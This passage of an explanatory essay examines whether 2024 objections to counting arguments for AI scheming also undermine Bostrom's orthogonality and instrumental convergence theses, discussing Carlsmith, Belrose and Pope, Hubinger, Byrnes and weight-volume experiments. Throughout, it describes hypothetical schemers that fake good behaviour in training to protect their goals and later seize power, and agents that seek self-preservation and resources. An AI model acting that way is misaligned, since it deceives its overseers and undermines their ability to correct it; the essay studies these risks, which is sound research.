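# Do the 2024 objections to counting arguments for scheming also apply to instrumental convergence and orthogonality?

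## The counting argument for scheming and the two older theses

The orthogonality thesis, the instrumental convergence thesis and the counting argument for scheming all concern what goals advanced AI systems might have. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the two theses in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The orthogonality thesis is that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that machines with very different goals would have reason to seek some of the same things, such as survival and resources, as means to those goals. The counting argument is newer and narrower. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examined it as a reason to expect that some AI systems will behave well in training only in order to gain power later. Writers on AI risk have used all three to argue that advanced AI could end in catastrophe. Since 2024, critics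 of the counting argument have suspected that the two older theses contain the mistake they see in that argument.

### Training and goals

Most leading AI systems are neural networks, large webs of simple processing units. A network's weights, numbers that set how strongly each unit acts on the next, determine what it does. Training algorithms, rather than people, set these numbers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the algorithms adjust them when the model makes mistakes, so that its performance improves. The usual method is gradient descent, called stochastic gradient descent (SGD) when it works through the data in small batches. A computer scores the network's output with a number L, which is higher for worse output. For each weight w, it then calculates how L would change if w changed slightly, and replaces w with w − η × ∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size.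 Each update is tiny, but training a model with over a trillion weights takes more than a million of them, according to a rough figure Carlsmith gives from an informal conversation.

Developers begin with pre-training, in which the model learns from billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. They then refine it, partly by reinforcement learning, giving positive feedback ("reward") for outputs they want and negative feedback for outputs they do not. They choose the data and the feedback, but they do not set the model's goals directly. Any goal the finished model has is a by-product of many small adjustments to its weights, and many other settings of the weights could have received the same score. A training method's tendency to arrive at some of these settings rather than others is called its inductive bias.

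A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to achieve a final goal. Bostrom's example is filing a tax return, which few people want to do for its own sake but which averts trouble that would interfere with much else that they want. Philosophers dispute whether neural networks have goals to which this distinction applies. Carlsmith assumes that the systems in question do, in that they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and acknowledges that this assumption is open to dispute.

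### Carlsmith's argument, strict and hazy

A schemer, in Carlsmith's sense, understands that it is in training and knows what training rewards. It cares about something beyond the "episode", roughly the period over which training pushes the model to do well. It aims for high reward because it expects this to give itself or other AIs more power later. Scheming is therefore more specific than lying to users or flattering them.

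Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. One model might collect them because it values gold coins. Another might value round gold objects, which leads to the same behavior if coins are the only round gold objects it meets in training. A third might value the reward itself. A schemer might want there to be as many paperclips as possible over all of time. It collects coins only because it reasons that doing so will let it keep its goal through training and may give it a chance to act on that goal afterwards. Its score therefore looks like the other models' scores.

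Carlsmith's argument has four steps:

1. A model that is not a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward.
2. A schemer can have any of a very wide range of long-term goals and still get high reward, provided that scheming is a good way to promote them.
3. In this sense there are "more" schemers than non-schemers among the models that get high reward.
4. So, other things equal, one should expect training to produce a schemer.

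The coin example shows why a non-schemer's goal has to be specific. It must be coins, something that tracks coins closely throughout training, or reward. A schemer's goal could be paperclips, staples or happiness, and it would still collect the coins. But this is true only if scheming works, and Carlsmith has doubts about that. Training keeps changing a model's weights even when the model performs well, so good performance might not protect its goal. Carlsmith imagines a person stacking bricks in the desert for a million years to earn money for charity, while a machine keeps altering their brain to make them better at it. The person might well end up obsessed with bricks.

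The word "more" also needs a measure, a rule for how much weight each part of the space of goals gets, because there seem to be infinitely many possible goals. Carlsmith acknowledges this and uses "count" loosely to mean a measure. He adds that a network on a real computer has only finitely many possible weight settings, so they could be counted literally. But a count of weight settings may not agree with a count of goals, since one goal may correspond to far more settings than another.

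Carlsmith calls the direct move from "there are more schemers" to "training probably produces a schemer" the strict counting argument, and does not put most weight on it. The difficulty is easiest to see in the odds. Let N_S and N_N be the numbers of schemers and non-schemers that get high reward, and let p_S and p_N be the average probability that training produces any particular one of each. Then:

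odds of a schemer = (N_S / N_N) × (p_S / p_N)

The strict argument gives a large value for N_S / N_N but in effect sets p_S / p_N to 1, as though training picked at random among the high-scoring models. Carlsmith sees no clear reason to think it does. In a toy example, there are 2^100 (about 10^30) schemer-like goals for every non-schemer goal, and each step of gradient descent can at least halve the set of remaining goals. An advantage worth 100 steps is enough to cancel the imbalance, and that is a tiny part of a million-step run. The ratio is invented, so the example doesn't tell us the actual risk, but it shows how quickly selection can outweigh a large difference in numbers. Someone who ignored selection in the same way would conclude that cars are almost impossible to build, because almost no arrangement of car parts is a car.

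A count can sometimes be evidence, however. Carlsmith imagines that Bob has gone out to eat in an area with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. This is some reason to guess that Bob ate Chinese food, but a weak one if he may simply prefer Mexican food. Someone who knows nothing about Bob's tastes may also be tempted to spread their belief across the cuisines rather than across the individual restaurants.

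Carlsmith finds a looser version, the hazy counting argument, more persuasive. If scheming is a good strategy, there seem to be "lots of ways" for a model to end up a schemer and still get high reward. The possibility therefore deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training will avoid schemers. The number of goals still matters somewhat in this version. Carlsmith contrasts the schemer with a model that seeks reward because it wants the laboratory's staff to get pay rises. Such a model would also perform well in training, but we don't need to take it very seriously, because so few goals lead to this kind of reward-seeking.

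Carlsmith calls the hazy argument unprincipled and informal. It is harder to refute than the strict one, but its conclusion is weaker, since "substantial weight" could mean 5 percent or 50. Carlsmith's overall estimate of the probability of scheming is about 25 percent, for a goal-directed, somewhat better-than-human model that understands its situation and was trained in the standard way on long, varied, real-world tasks. The estimate reflects many considerations besides the counting argument, and Carlsmith describes it as a gut estimate.

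### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom writes that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which leaves open whether a wiser or more fully rational being would reject some goals. In one of Bostrom's examples, a machine that could be a superb planner has the sole fundamental goal of counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis is about what is logically possible. It does not imply that giving a superintelligent machine a chosen goal would be easy in practice.

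The instrumental convergence thesis concerns means. Bostrom holds that certain instrumental values would help an agent to succeed in many kinds of situation, whichever of "a wide range of final goals" it has, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. A machine that wants only to calculate the digits of pi, for example, may place no value on its own existence. But it will calculate no more digits if someone switches it off, and it would calculate them faster with more computers, so it has reason to stay on and to acquire computers. The sand-counting machine has similar reasons. Bostrom's list of convergent values includes self-preservation, protection of one's final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, observes that many if not all of these are forms of power.

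Bostrom's formulation uses the word "implying" to connect the claim that certain things would be useful to have with the claim that agents will pursue them, but the first can be true when the second is false. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, and Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, both separate the two claims. Gallow gives the example of a billionaire's fortune, which would help with many of Gallow's ends but which Gallow is not at all likely to pursue, given the time it would take and the chance of failure. Thorstad adds that a forecast of catastrophe needs an even stronger claim, that agents are likely to seek power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity.

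The counting argument uses instrumental convergence as a premise. Carlsmith's claim that a very wide range of goals would motivate scheming is instrumental convergence applied to a model in training, where good behaviour is a means to many different goals. In the most common story about schemers, the model protects its goal for the reason Bostrom gave in 2012, that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later. Refuting instrumental convergence in this form would therefore remove a premise from the counting argument. But the counting argument could fail at the step from numbers to probabilities even if that premise is true.

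### How the classic argument joins them

The classic argument for catastrophe uses both theses. A superintelligent machine could have any goal. Most possible goals make no provision for humans, so the machine's goal is probably bad for them. Most goals also give the machine a reason to gain power. So a superintelligent machine will, by default, seek power at humanity's expense, and it will probably succeed. Gallow attributes reasoning of this kind to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which existential catastrophe is the "default outcome". In 2012, Bostrom concluded more cautiously that nobody should simply assume that a superintelligence will share the values people associate with wisdom, or that a machine whose goal is to calculate the digits of pi will leave humans alone.

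Versions of the argument differ in whether and how they get from "might" to "probably". In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, Müller and Cannon reconstruct a version with two premises: superintelligence is possible and would be out of human control, and orthogonality is true. From these they derive only that a superintelligence might have a goal at odds with human existence. A blog post, *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), presents the usual supplement before criticising it. According to this supplement, an AI's goal will land somewhere in a vast space, and the goals compatible with human survival make up a tiny part of that space. So, without good reason to think that training selects strongly for friendly goals, the AI's goal will probably lie elsewhere. Tarsney's reconstruction relies instead on the difficulty of alignment, which means getting AI agents to want what their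 makers intend. If agents with most final goals tend to seek power, developers will find it hard to be very confident before deployment that training has removed the tendency.

The table sorts the steps by whether they mention training and whether they involve a claim about "most" goals or models.

| Step | Training? | "Most"? |
|---|---|---|
| Non-schemers need fairly specific goals to get high reward | Yes | No |
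| A very wide range of goals would lead a schemer to get high reward | Yes | Loosely ("wide range") |
| More schemers than non-schemers get high reward, so training will probably produce a schemer | Yes | Yes |
| More or less any goal can go with high intelligence | No | No |
| Certain means are useful for a wide range of goals | No | Loosely ("wide range") |
| Many intelligent agents will probably pursue those means | No | Loosely ("many") |
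| Most possible goals are bad for humans, so a superintelligence's goal probably is too | Only as a proviso, in some versions | Yes |
| Developers will find it hard to train bad tendencies out | Yes | No |
| A superintelligence that seeks power will gain it, at humanity's expense | No | No |

Orthogonality gets a "no" in the last column because the thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and final goals could exist. It needs no weights on the possibilities, even though "more or less any" sounds like a quantity. The phrase "wide range" in the instrumental convergence thesis is harder to classify. One can check that computers would help with calculating digits of pi, counting grains of sand and making paperclips without asking what share of all goals these cover. Tarsney, however, reads the thesis as a claim about most final goals, which would need a measure just as Carlsmith's "more"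 does.

The two arguments also count different things. The classic argument, in its simplest form, counts all possible goals. Carlsmith recognises that this neglects developers' power to select among them, and he presents the counting argument as an attempt to do better, because it compares numbers only among models that get high reward. If even this more careful count cannot support its conclusion, a count of all possible goals gives weaker support still.

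In February 2024, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope rejected both the strict and the hazy counting arguments for scheming in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, because both infer probabilities from counts. The following month, Belrose challenged orthogonality and Bostrom's wider argument in a recorded discussion, *Deconstructing Bostrom's Classic Argument for AI Doom*. If the argument for scheming fails because it infers probabilities from counts, do orthogonality, instrumental convergence and Bostrom's argument fail too?

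## The indifference and overfitting objections of 2024

Belrose and Pope attack the step from "more schemers than non-schemers get high reward" to "training will probably produce a schemer" with a parody, an argument of the same form whose conclusion is plainly false. They trace the error in both arguments to the principle of indifference, which assigns possibilities equal probability when there is no known reason to favour one over another. Several defenders replied that a proper counting argument does not count what the parody counts.

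### The overfitting parody

A network overfits when it fits its training examples but fails on new ones. It generalises when it does well on the new ones too. The parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* has four steps, which match the steps of the argument for scheming:

1. To generalise, a network must compute a fairly specific function, that is, a fairly specific assignment of outputs to inputs.
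2. A network that overfits can give almost any output on inputs it has not seen.
3. In this sense there are "more" networks that overfit than networks that generalise.
4. So, other things equal, one should expect training to produce a network that overfits.

Suppose, for example, that a network has answered all its training questions correctly and now faces 20 new yes/no questions. It could answer them in 2^20 = 1,048,576 ways. One of these patterns is entirely right, 20 contain one mistake and 190 contain two, so only 211 patterns, or about one in 5,000, get 18 or more right. If every pattern were equally likely, training would not improve the network's accuracy on new questions.

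Belrose and Pope take their own example from an experiment by Caballero and colleagues, who trained a network to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000, or about 10^430,100,828, ways to assign a sum to every pair. The training set had 992 problems, and about 10^430,096,561 of these functions answer all of them correctly. Roughly one in 10^185,000,000 of those also gets more than half of the other problems right. Yet networks trained on such problems learn to add numbers they have not seen.

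People once took the parody's conclusion seriously. *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning*, a popular 2006 textbook, illustrates the worry with polynomials. Infinitely many of them pass through any given set of points, and almost all of them predict the next point very badly. In practice, wider networks usually generalise better than narrow ones, at least when the training settings are scaled to suit their width. On the textbook's reasoning they should do worse, since they can compute more functions and most of the extra ones are bad.

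Belrose and Pope argue that networks can compute functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. They cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately rewarded networks for failing on a set of held-out examples. These "poisoned" networks were nearly perfect on the training data but scored below 53 percent on new data, where guessing would score 50. Networks trained normally on the same task scored 98.5 percent. The weights of the poisoned networks were often close to those of good ones, so gradient descent passes near many bad solutions and still ends at a good one.

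So the inference from a count of functions to a probability fails badly. In terms of Carlsmith's odds, the functions that overfit vastly outnumber those that generalize, but training is more likely to produce a given function that generalizes by an even larger factor. Belrose and Pope add that the parody has stronger premises than the argument for scheming, because one can calculate how many functions overfit the addition problems, whereas nobody has calculated how many models would scheme.

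The parody does not show that training avoids schemers. Unlike an overfitter, a schemer will correctly solve addition problems it has never seen, as long as it thinks good answers serve its plans. Networks do well on new test questions, which therefore rules out the parody's overfitters but not schemers.

### Equal weights on what?

Belrose and Pope argue that the principle of indifference seems obviously right for coins and dice because people make dice to be fair, and would use some other object for random choices if dice were not. Even with dice, the principle gives the right answer only if we divide up the outcomes in the right way. A falling die can turn through any angle about three axes, and giving all the angles equal weight would imply that dice often come to rest on a corner, which they almost never do. We could also divide the outcomes of anything into "it happens" and "it doesn't",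 which would give every event a probability of 50 percent.

The classic demonstration is a puzzle that the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published in 1889. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the rim. Now draw a chord, a straight line from one point on the rim to another, at random. How likely is it that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle? There are at least three ways to work this out:

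- **Choose the two ends at random.** Turn the triangle so that one corner sits at one end of the chord. The chord is longer than a side only if its other end falls on the arc between the two remaining corners, which is a third of the rim. The probability is 1/3.
- **Choose the distance from the centre at random.** Each side of the triangle lies half a radius from the centre, and a chord is longer than a side if it lies closer in than that. The probability is 1/2.
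- **Choose the midpoint at random.** The midpoint must fall inside a smaller circle with half the radius, and that circle has a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

Each calculation gives equal weight to all the possibilities it counts, and none contains a mistake. Their results differ because weighting end points equally means weighting midpoints unequally. The puzzle goes away once we specify how the chord is made. Spinning two pointers and joining the places where they stop produces a long chord a third of the time, while throwing darts evenly over the circle and using each as a midpoint produces one a quarter of the time.

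Goals are at least as easy to divide up in different ways. If we divide the models that get high reward into schemers and non-schemers, equal weights give scheming a probability of 50 percent. If we instead list them by their long-run goals (paperclips, staples, happiness and so on), schemers take up nearly the whole list. The principle of indifference doesn't specify which division to use.

The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed a restriction that would save the principle from such cases. If one variable explains another, he argues, we should apply equal weights to the explanatory one and work out the other's probabilities from it. In a puzzle due to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre. Equal weights on side length give a probability of 1/2 that the next cube has a side shorter than half a metre. Equal weights on volume give 1/8, because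 a half-metre cube has a volume of an eighth of a cubic metre. If the workers set a machine to a length, which determines the volume, then under Huemer's rule we should apply equal weights to length.

Belrose and Pope do not accept Huemer's rule, and they argue that it would not support the counting argument even if it were correct. The rule would allow equal probabilities to be assigned to goals only if goals explain behaviour rather than merely describe it. They call this view goal realism and reject it. Someone who did accept the rule might look for something more basic than goals or behaviour. A network's weights determine everything it does, and its starting weights, the data and the training method explain why it has those weights.

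According to Huemer, the dominant response to the paradoxes is to declare the principle of indifference false, and Belrose and Pope agree with that response. Carlsmith objects that they have not put anything in its place. Rejecting the principle may also mean rejecting some ordinary reasoning. Suppose one of the 1,000 people in a town is a murderer. The probability that it is Mortimer P. Snodgrass seems to be about one in a thousand, although nobody designed the town to be fair, as people do with dice. An account of probability that forbids this answer would have to explain why it seems so sensible.

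The challenge is fair, but the town is an easier case than the space of goals, because people come in natural units and goals do not. No detective would spread suspicion equally over surnames or shoe sizes. But "wants paperclips" could count as one goal, or as a thousand goals that differ in the size and colour of the paperclips. One can therefore accept the answer about Mortimer and still doubt that there is any such answer about goals.

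### Bob's night out

Belrose and Pope think their objections also defeat Carlsmith's hazy counting argument. They point out that there may be "lots of ways" to end up with a schemer, but there are also lots of ways to overfit, and networks overfit far less than this would suggest.

Carlsmith's reply extends the story of Bob, who ate out in an area full of Chinese restaurants. Suppose the city also has 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room. Knowing nothing else, we might have guessed that Bob spent last weekend at the cinema. We then learn that he likes golf and played golf. Carlsmith sees little reason for this to change our guess about where Bob ate. The cinema guess was sensible given what we knew, and sensible guesses often turn out wrong. Carlsmith likewise thinks it would have been reasonable to give substantial weight to overfitting before anyone had seen the results.

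The analogy understates the evidence. Bob's round of golf is a single surprising result, but networks generalise across a huge variety of tasks. Gradient descent produced all those results, and it would also have to produce any schemers. In a closer analogy, Bob would have chosen the rarer option on almost every outing for years. We would then stop using the number of restaurants to predict his dinner, though we still would not know what he likes to eat.

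Carlsmith questions this last point. If the lack of overfitting is to count as evidence against schemers, training should favour some property that non-schemers have and schemers lack. Behaving the same way on training data and new data is not enough, since a schemer pursues the same goal on both. The property might be simplicity, which is a common explanation of why networks generalise. But some people argue that schemers have an advantage in simplicity, because a schemer can do well in training with a very simple goal.

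Belrose and Pope do offer other reasons to think that training is biased against schemers. One is that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little in response to small changes in input, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour drastically when it noticed a subtle sign that it could escape. They conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 percent or less. That estimate has to rest on reasons like this one, because the parody and the paradoxes only remove a reason to expect schemers, which doesn't show that schemers are very improbable. Carlsmith agrees that positive evidence about the biases of training could make schemers seem quite unlikely, and would rather see critics argue for that directly.

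### Counting weights instead of functions

The AI researcher Alex Turner sided with Belrose and Pope in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024). In a note of 5 March 2024, Turner reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, agreed that one cannot validly count functions. But Hubinger maintained that the counting arguments he had in mind were always about parameterisations (settings of a network's weights) or about computer programs weighted by their simplicity.

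The difference matters because many settings of the weights can compute the same function. In a network with 64 units in its middle layer, those units and their connections can be shuffled into about 10^89 different orders without changing any output. Shuffling helps nearly all functions equally, but idle units favour simple ones. If a function needs only three of the 64 units, many of the weights attached to the other 61 can vary widely without affecting the output, while a function that needs all 64 has no such slack.

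Hubinger illustrates the point with data points that lie on a straight line. There are a vast number of ways to memorise the points, but there are also a vast number of programs that draw the line, since one can take the shortest and add any amount of code that does nothing. Anyone who counts every way of memorising the points must therefore count all of these programs too, rather than treating the line as a single solution.

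In a comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that counting and simplicity are "two sides of the same coin", because a simpler specification leaves more bits that can take any value. He concludes that neither predicts overfitting.

As an invented example, let a program be a string of 40 bits, with all strings equally likely. Suppose a general rule that gets every question right takes 10 bits to write. The other 30 bits are idle, so 2^30 strings (about 1.07 billion) carry out the rule. A program that memorises needs 15 bits to store the training answers and 20 more to fix its answers to the 20 unseen yes/no questions. That leaves 5 idle bits, so only 2^5 = 32 strings produce each pattern of unseen answers. There are 2^20 patterns, so 2^25 strings (about 34 million) memorise, and the strings that carry out the rule outnumber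 them by 32 to 1.

The 20 unseen questions don't affect the result, because they multiply the number of patterns by 2^20 but also divide the number of strings for each pattern by 2^20. The freedom that makes the parody look powerful therefore gives the memorising programs no advantage here, and the result depends only on comparing 10 bits with 15. The memorising programs could win with other lengths, but a table of answers gets longer as the training data grow, and a rule does not. Storing the 992 sums of the addition example one by one would take about 14,000 bits, and a program that adds can be far shorter.

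Byrnes then applies the same reasoning to goals. Statements such as "the goal is aardvark" and "the goal is abacus" far outnumber "the goal is helpfulness". Equivalently, "the goal is" is a shorter string than "the goal is helpfulness", and whatever random bits come next will serve as the goal. In the example of 40-bit strings, if a capable planner takes 20 bits and the next 6 name its goal, there are 64 possible goals, each with 2^14 strings. If one of those goals is helpfulness and the other 63 all lead the planner to scheme, schemers outnumber helpful planners 63 to 1.

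A program that memorises has to contain a table of training answers, which cancels out its freedom. A schemer's freedom still counts because it needs no table. Its planner can work out the right answers from almost any goal, since it has to give them to get through training. Somebody can therefore accept everything that Belrose and Pope say about overfitting and still worry about scheming.

The toy model, however, assumes a separate place for the goal, which Belrose and Pope think real networks are unlikely to have. It also assumes that almost every goal leads to scheming and that scheming requires no extra machinery. If a schemer instead needs 8 more bits of machinery to work out whether it is in training and what its overseers want to see, each scheming goal gets 2^6 strings instead of 2^14, and strings for the helpful program outnumber those for schemers by about 4 to 1. Carlsmith also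 suspects that the extra thinking a schemer must do matters more than any advantage of a simpler goal.

Byrnes replies that the question is about very capable systems, which can already plan far ahead and deceive, whether or not they use those abilities for scheming. Byrnes concedes that deception takes more computation than honesty, since the system has to keep track of both the truth and its story. This counts against scheming, although perhaps only by a minute amount. Byrnes also grants that counting arguments are negligible evidence of doom if something else already rules out this kind of scheming. The reply seems to succeed against the parody. As a case for expecting schemers, it depends on what abilities a system has and how much extra computation it takes to use them for scheming, and we can't learn either by counting goals.

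Another question is whether bit strings are a good model of neural networks. Hubinger's weighting by simplicity is the Solomonoff prior, in which each extra bit halves a program's weight. Belrose accepts that networks are biased towards functions that are "simple" in some sense, but would be shocked if that sense had anything to do with the length of the shortest program.

Turner sees a problem with either reading of Hubinger's arguments. If they are about programs, they have even less to do with neural networks than a count of functions does. If they are about settings of the weights, nobody understands the space of settings well enough to make them, as Hubinger agrees. Recovering the argument would require knowing how much of that space leads to scheming. Turner doubts that anyone can predict this for future systems, and adds that some arguments may not be recoverable. The criticism applies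 only to systems that developers pre-train and then adjust lightly with human feedback, not to those they deliberately train to act as autonomous agents.

### Measuring the volumes

Since at least 2020, researchers have measured quantities like the one Turner asked for, though not for schemers. If each weight is treated as a coordinate, a network with a million weights is a point in a million-dimensional space, and the networks that behave in a given way fill a region with some volume. According to the volume hypothesis, networks generalise mainly because, among all the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise take up much more volume than those that do not. Gradient descent would then find settings that generalise largely because they fill most of the space it could end up in.

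Belrose has worked on one of the methods, which builds on measurements of ordinary and poisoned networks that Huang and colleagues made in 2020. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, start from a trained network and change its weights in a random direction until its behaviour differs by more than a small fixed amount. They repeat this in many directions and use the distances to estimate the volume in which the behaviour stays nearly the same. They measure this volume using the probability distribution from which programmers draw a network's starting weights, usually a bell curve for each weight, rather than counting every part of the space equally. The result is therefore the probability of getting that behaviour from randomly drawn starting weights without any training. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate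 it at about one in 10^360,000,000.

That number does not show how likely training is to produce the model, but researchers can compare such numbers between networks. Scherlis and Belrose trained an ordinary image classifier and a poisoned one, and the poisoned one ended up with the smaller volume, as the volume hypothesis predicts. For much of training, though, the poisoned network had the larger volume. Its volume fell below the ordinary network's only after about 30,000 steps, when the two also began to differ sharply on new images. The simplest version of the method underestimates volume by millions of orders of magnitude, and Scherlis and Belrose do not know how accurate their improved version is.

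Large volume does not always go with good behaviour, either. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) also found that poisoned networks usually have smaller volumes. But they then took networks trained on all of MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, and measured their volumes when the only requirement was to fit a small fraction of the images. These networks fit that fraction and recognise new digits far better than networks trained on the fraction alone, yet their volumes are much smaller, and training on the fraction never finds them. Adding data shrinks almost all the volumes, but it shrinks those of the worse solutions faster, until the better solutions have relatively large volumes.

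This weakens the case for optimism based on the volume hypothesis. With too little data, the largest region contains solutions that fit the training data but do poorly elsewhere, while much better solutions are in regions too small for training to find. If the behaviour developers want occupies a similarly small region, training will not find it through volume until the data rule out the larger alternatives. Fan and colleagues also found exceptions in modular arithmetic and in a task where the network separates points on two-dimensional spirals. In both, training sometimes found solutions with less volume than the better ones it missed. They suggest that many small regions with similar behaviour may have more total volume than one large region, which a measurement around a single network would not reveal.

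*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) contains the most literal count so far, made to explain why earlier experiments disagreed. One group drew weights at random until a network fit its training data, and found that such networks generalised worse than those trained by gradient descent. Another group estimated volumes by a method from physics and found that typical solutions generalised about as well as trained ones, or better. The first group used at most 32 training examples, because random drawing is too slow with more, while the second used much larger sets.

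Pakman and colleagues filled this gap using networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1. Their smallest network has 75,958 weights, and so 2^75,958 possible settings. That is too many to check, but a sampling technique called the Wang–Landau algorithm can estimate how many settings reach given scores on the training data and on new data. It moves between settings, favoring combinations of scores it has visited less often, which lets it reach very rare ones. They compared the most common kind of perfect fit to the training data with what gradient descent finds, using three network designs, two sets of images and 30, 300 or 600 training examples. Gradient descent generally did better on new data, but its advantage tended to shrink as the training set grew.

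The result of a counting argument therefore depends heavily on what is counted. Almost all functions that fit the training data are useless on new data, but with enough data, a typical setting of the weights that fits perfectly comes much closer to what training actually produces. Belrose and Pope were right that we can learn next to nothing about training by counting functions, and Hubinger was right that a count over weights need not fail in the same way. How closely training follows volume in weight space is still an open question. Scherlis and Belrose think training probably does not sample networks strictly in proportion to their starting probability and their fit to the data.

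These experiments don't show whether schemers occupy more of the space than non-schemers. They sort networks by their scores on new data, and a competent schemer would score well. They also use small networks, and the volume around one trained network is not the volume of a whole class. To compare the two classes, someone would have to recognise each kind of network wherever it occurs in the space and add up the volumes of its regions. Scherlis and Belrose hope that their estimates will eventually help to detect scheming, but so far Turner is still right that nobody can say which kind occupies more of the space.

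### Three questions for any count of goals

The dispute over scheming leaves three questions to put to any argument that moves from what most possible goals would lead to, to what an AI system will probably do:

- What is the space? It might consist of functions, programs, settings of a network's weights, or goals.
- What weights do the parts of the space get? Equal weights on one description of the possibilities are usually unequal weights on another.
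- What ties those weights to the way people make AI systems?

The overfitting parody gives every function equal weight, but nothing connects that weighting to gradient descent. The distribution of initial network parameters is more closely connected to training, because programmers draw from it before training begins. But it is a distribution over parameters, so a further step is needed to get from a region of parameter space to a goal.

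## Orthogonality as a claim about possible minds

The indifference objection applies to arguments that assign weights to possibilities. Bostrom's statement of the orthogonality thesis doesn't, but people have used the name for at least three different claims, and one of them assigns weights.

### Three claims with one name

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of AI, distinguishes a weak and a strong form in Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on a website of explanatory essays. The third claim is that a mind of a given intelligence is equally likely to have any goal. Neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky defines the thesis that way, but the name invites it, because "orthogonal" can also mean "uncorrelated". If i is a level of intelligence and g is a goal, the three claims are:

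- **Weak form:** for more or less every i and g, there is a possible agent with intelligence i and goal g.
- **Strong form:** an agent that wants g for its own sake can be as good at achieving g as an equally intelligent agent that somebody pays to achieve it.
- **Equal likelihood:** at any given i, the probability P(g | i) is the same for every g.

Only the last of these contains a probability. A related but milder claim is independence, P(g | i) = P(g), which means that knowing how intelligent a machine is would not change the probability that it has a given goal. Independence also requires a probability distribution over goals, though it need not be uniform.

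Yudkowsky explains the strong form with a bribe. Suppose aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made. We would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, and we would still remember to eat. An agent that simply wants paperclips has to solve the same two problems, predicting how many paperclips a plan would produce and finding a plan that produces a lot. According to the strong form, it can solve them at least as well as we could. That would be false if, for example, a mind could go on wanting paperclips only if it was not intelligent enough to notice that they are pointless.

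Some goals are impossible for any agent to achieve. For example, nobody could make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, however much they were paid. An agent with this goal would fail, but its failure would not count against the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, because the difficulty comes from the goal itself.

### Why the weak form needs no measure

Suppose there were a million possible designs for a superintelligent machine, 999,999 with the goal of human happiness and one with the goal of making paperclips. The weak form of orthogonality would hold for both goals. The probability that somebody builds the paperclip machine could be anything from zero to one, depending on how people choose among the designs, but the design is possible in every case. Similarly, Bertrand's three ways of drawing a random chord give different probabilities of a long chord, but all three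 can produce one.

The overfitting parody doesn't undermine existence claims either. Belrose and Pope accept that overfit networks are possible and object only to inferring that training will probably produce one.

One argument for the weak form does involve counting. If it takes a million bits to specify a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, so a statement of the form "some mind has this property" has that many chances to be true. But having many chances doesn't guarantee that the statement is true. For example, there are infinitely many even numbers greater than 2, and none is prime. Arbital also includes the worry that the argument proves too much, since it would equally support the existence of highly capable minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5.

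A recipe for building such minds would be better evidence. Stuart Armstrong offers one in *General purpose intelligence*, a defence of the thesis aimed mainly at philosophers. Let U be a number that measures how far an agent has achieved its goal, such as the number of paperclips in existence. An idealised planner works out the expected value of U under each policy π open to it, and follows the policy with the highest:

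choose π to maximise E[U | π]

The procedure is the same whatever U measures. We could replace the number of paperclips with a measure of human happiness without changing anything else. Armstrong's example of such a planner is AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run. Computable versions exist, but they need impractical amounts of computing power.

The example is limited because, according to Arbital, one of the computable versions, AIXI-tl, can care only about its own sensory input. It could want to see paperclips through its camera, but it would be hard to make it want paperclips to exist. Other idealised designs do not have this restriction. In any case, the weak form requires only one possible agent for each goal, so a proof that neural networks could never want paperclips would not refute it.

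Armstrong must still extend his argument from agents with limitless computing power to agents that could exist in our world. He imagines giving the limitless agent a goal G and the task of designing a smaller machine that pursues G as effectively as possible. If the agent can succeed, such a machine is possible. Someone who denies that it is possible must believe that no designer, however intelligent, could create it and that no training or evolution could produce it. This puts the burden of proof on the sceptic to explain what would go wrong. The argument is not quite a proof, because the thought experiment doesn't show that the designer would succeed for every G.

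Armstrong says the orthogonality thesis is false if read literally. An agent that wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long, and a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to write down would cripple any agent that had to consult it. He therefore restricts the thesis to goals that are simple enough to be feasible and do not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

One objection in the online discussion of *beliefs are chosen to serve goals* is that some goals do not fit into a very simple model of the world; a creature with a worm's mind, for example, cannot want to abolish income tax. This is a good objection to pairing every goal with every level of intelligence, but it only rules out unintelligent agents with sophisticated goals. The argument about AI risk depends on the possibility of highly intelligent agents with bad or trivial goals, and Armstrong's restricted thesis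 is also about highly intelligent agents.

### Trivial, false or unintelligible

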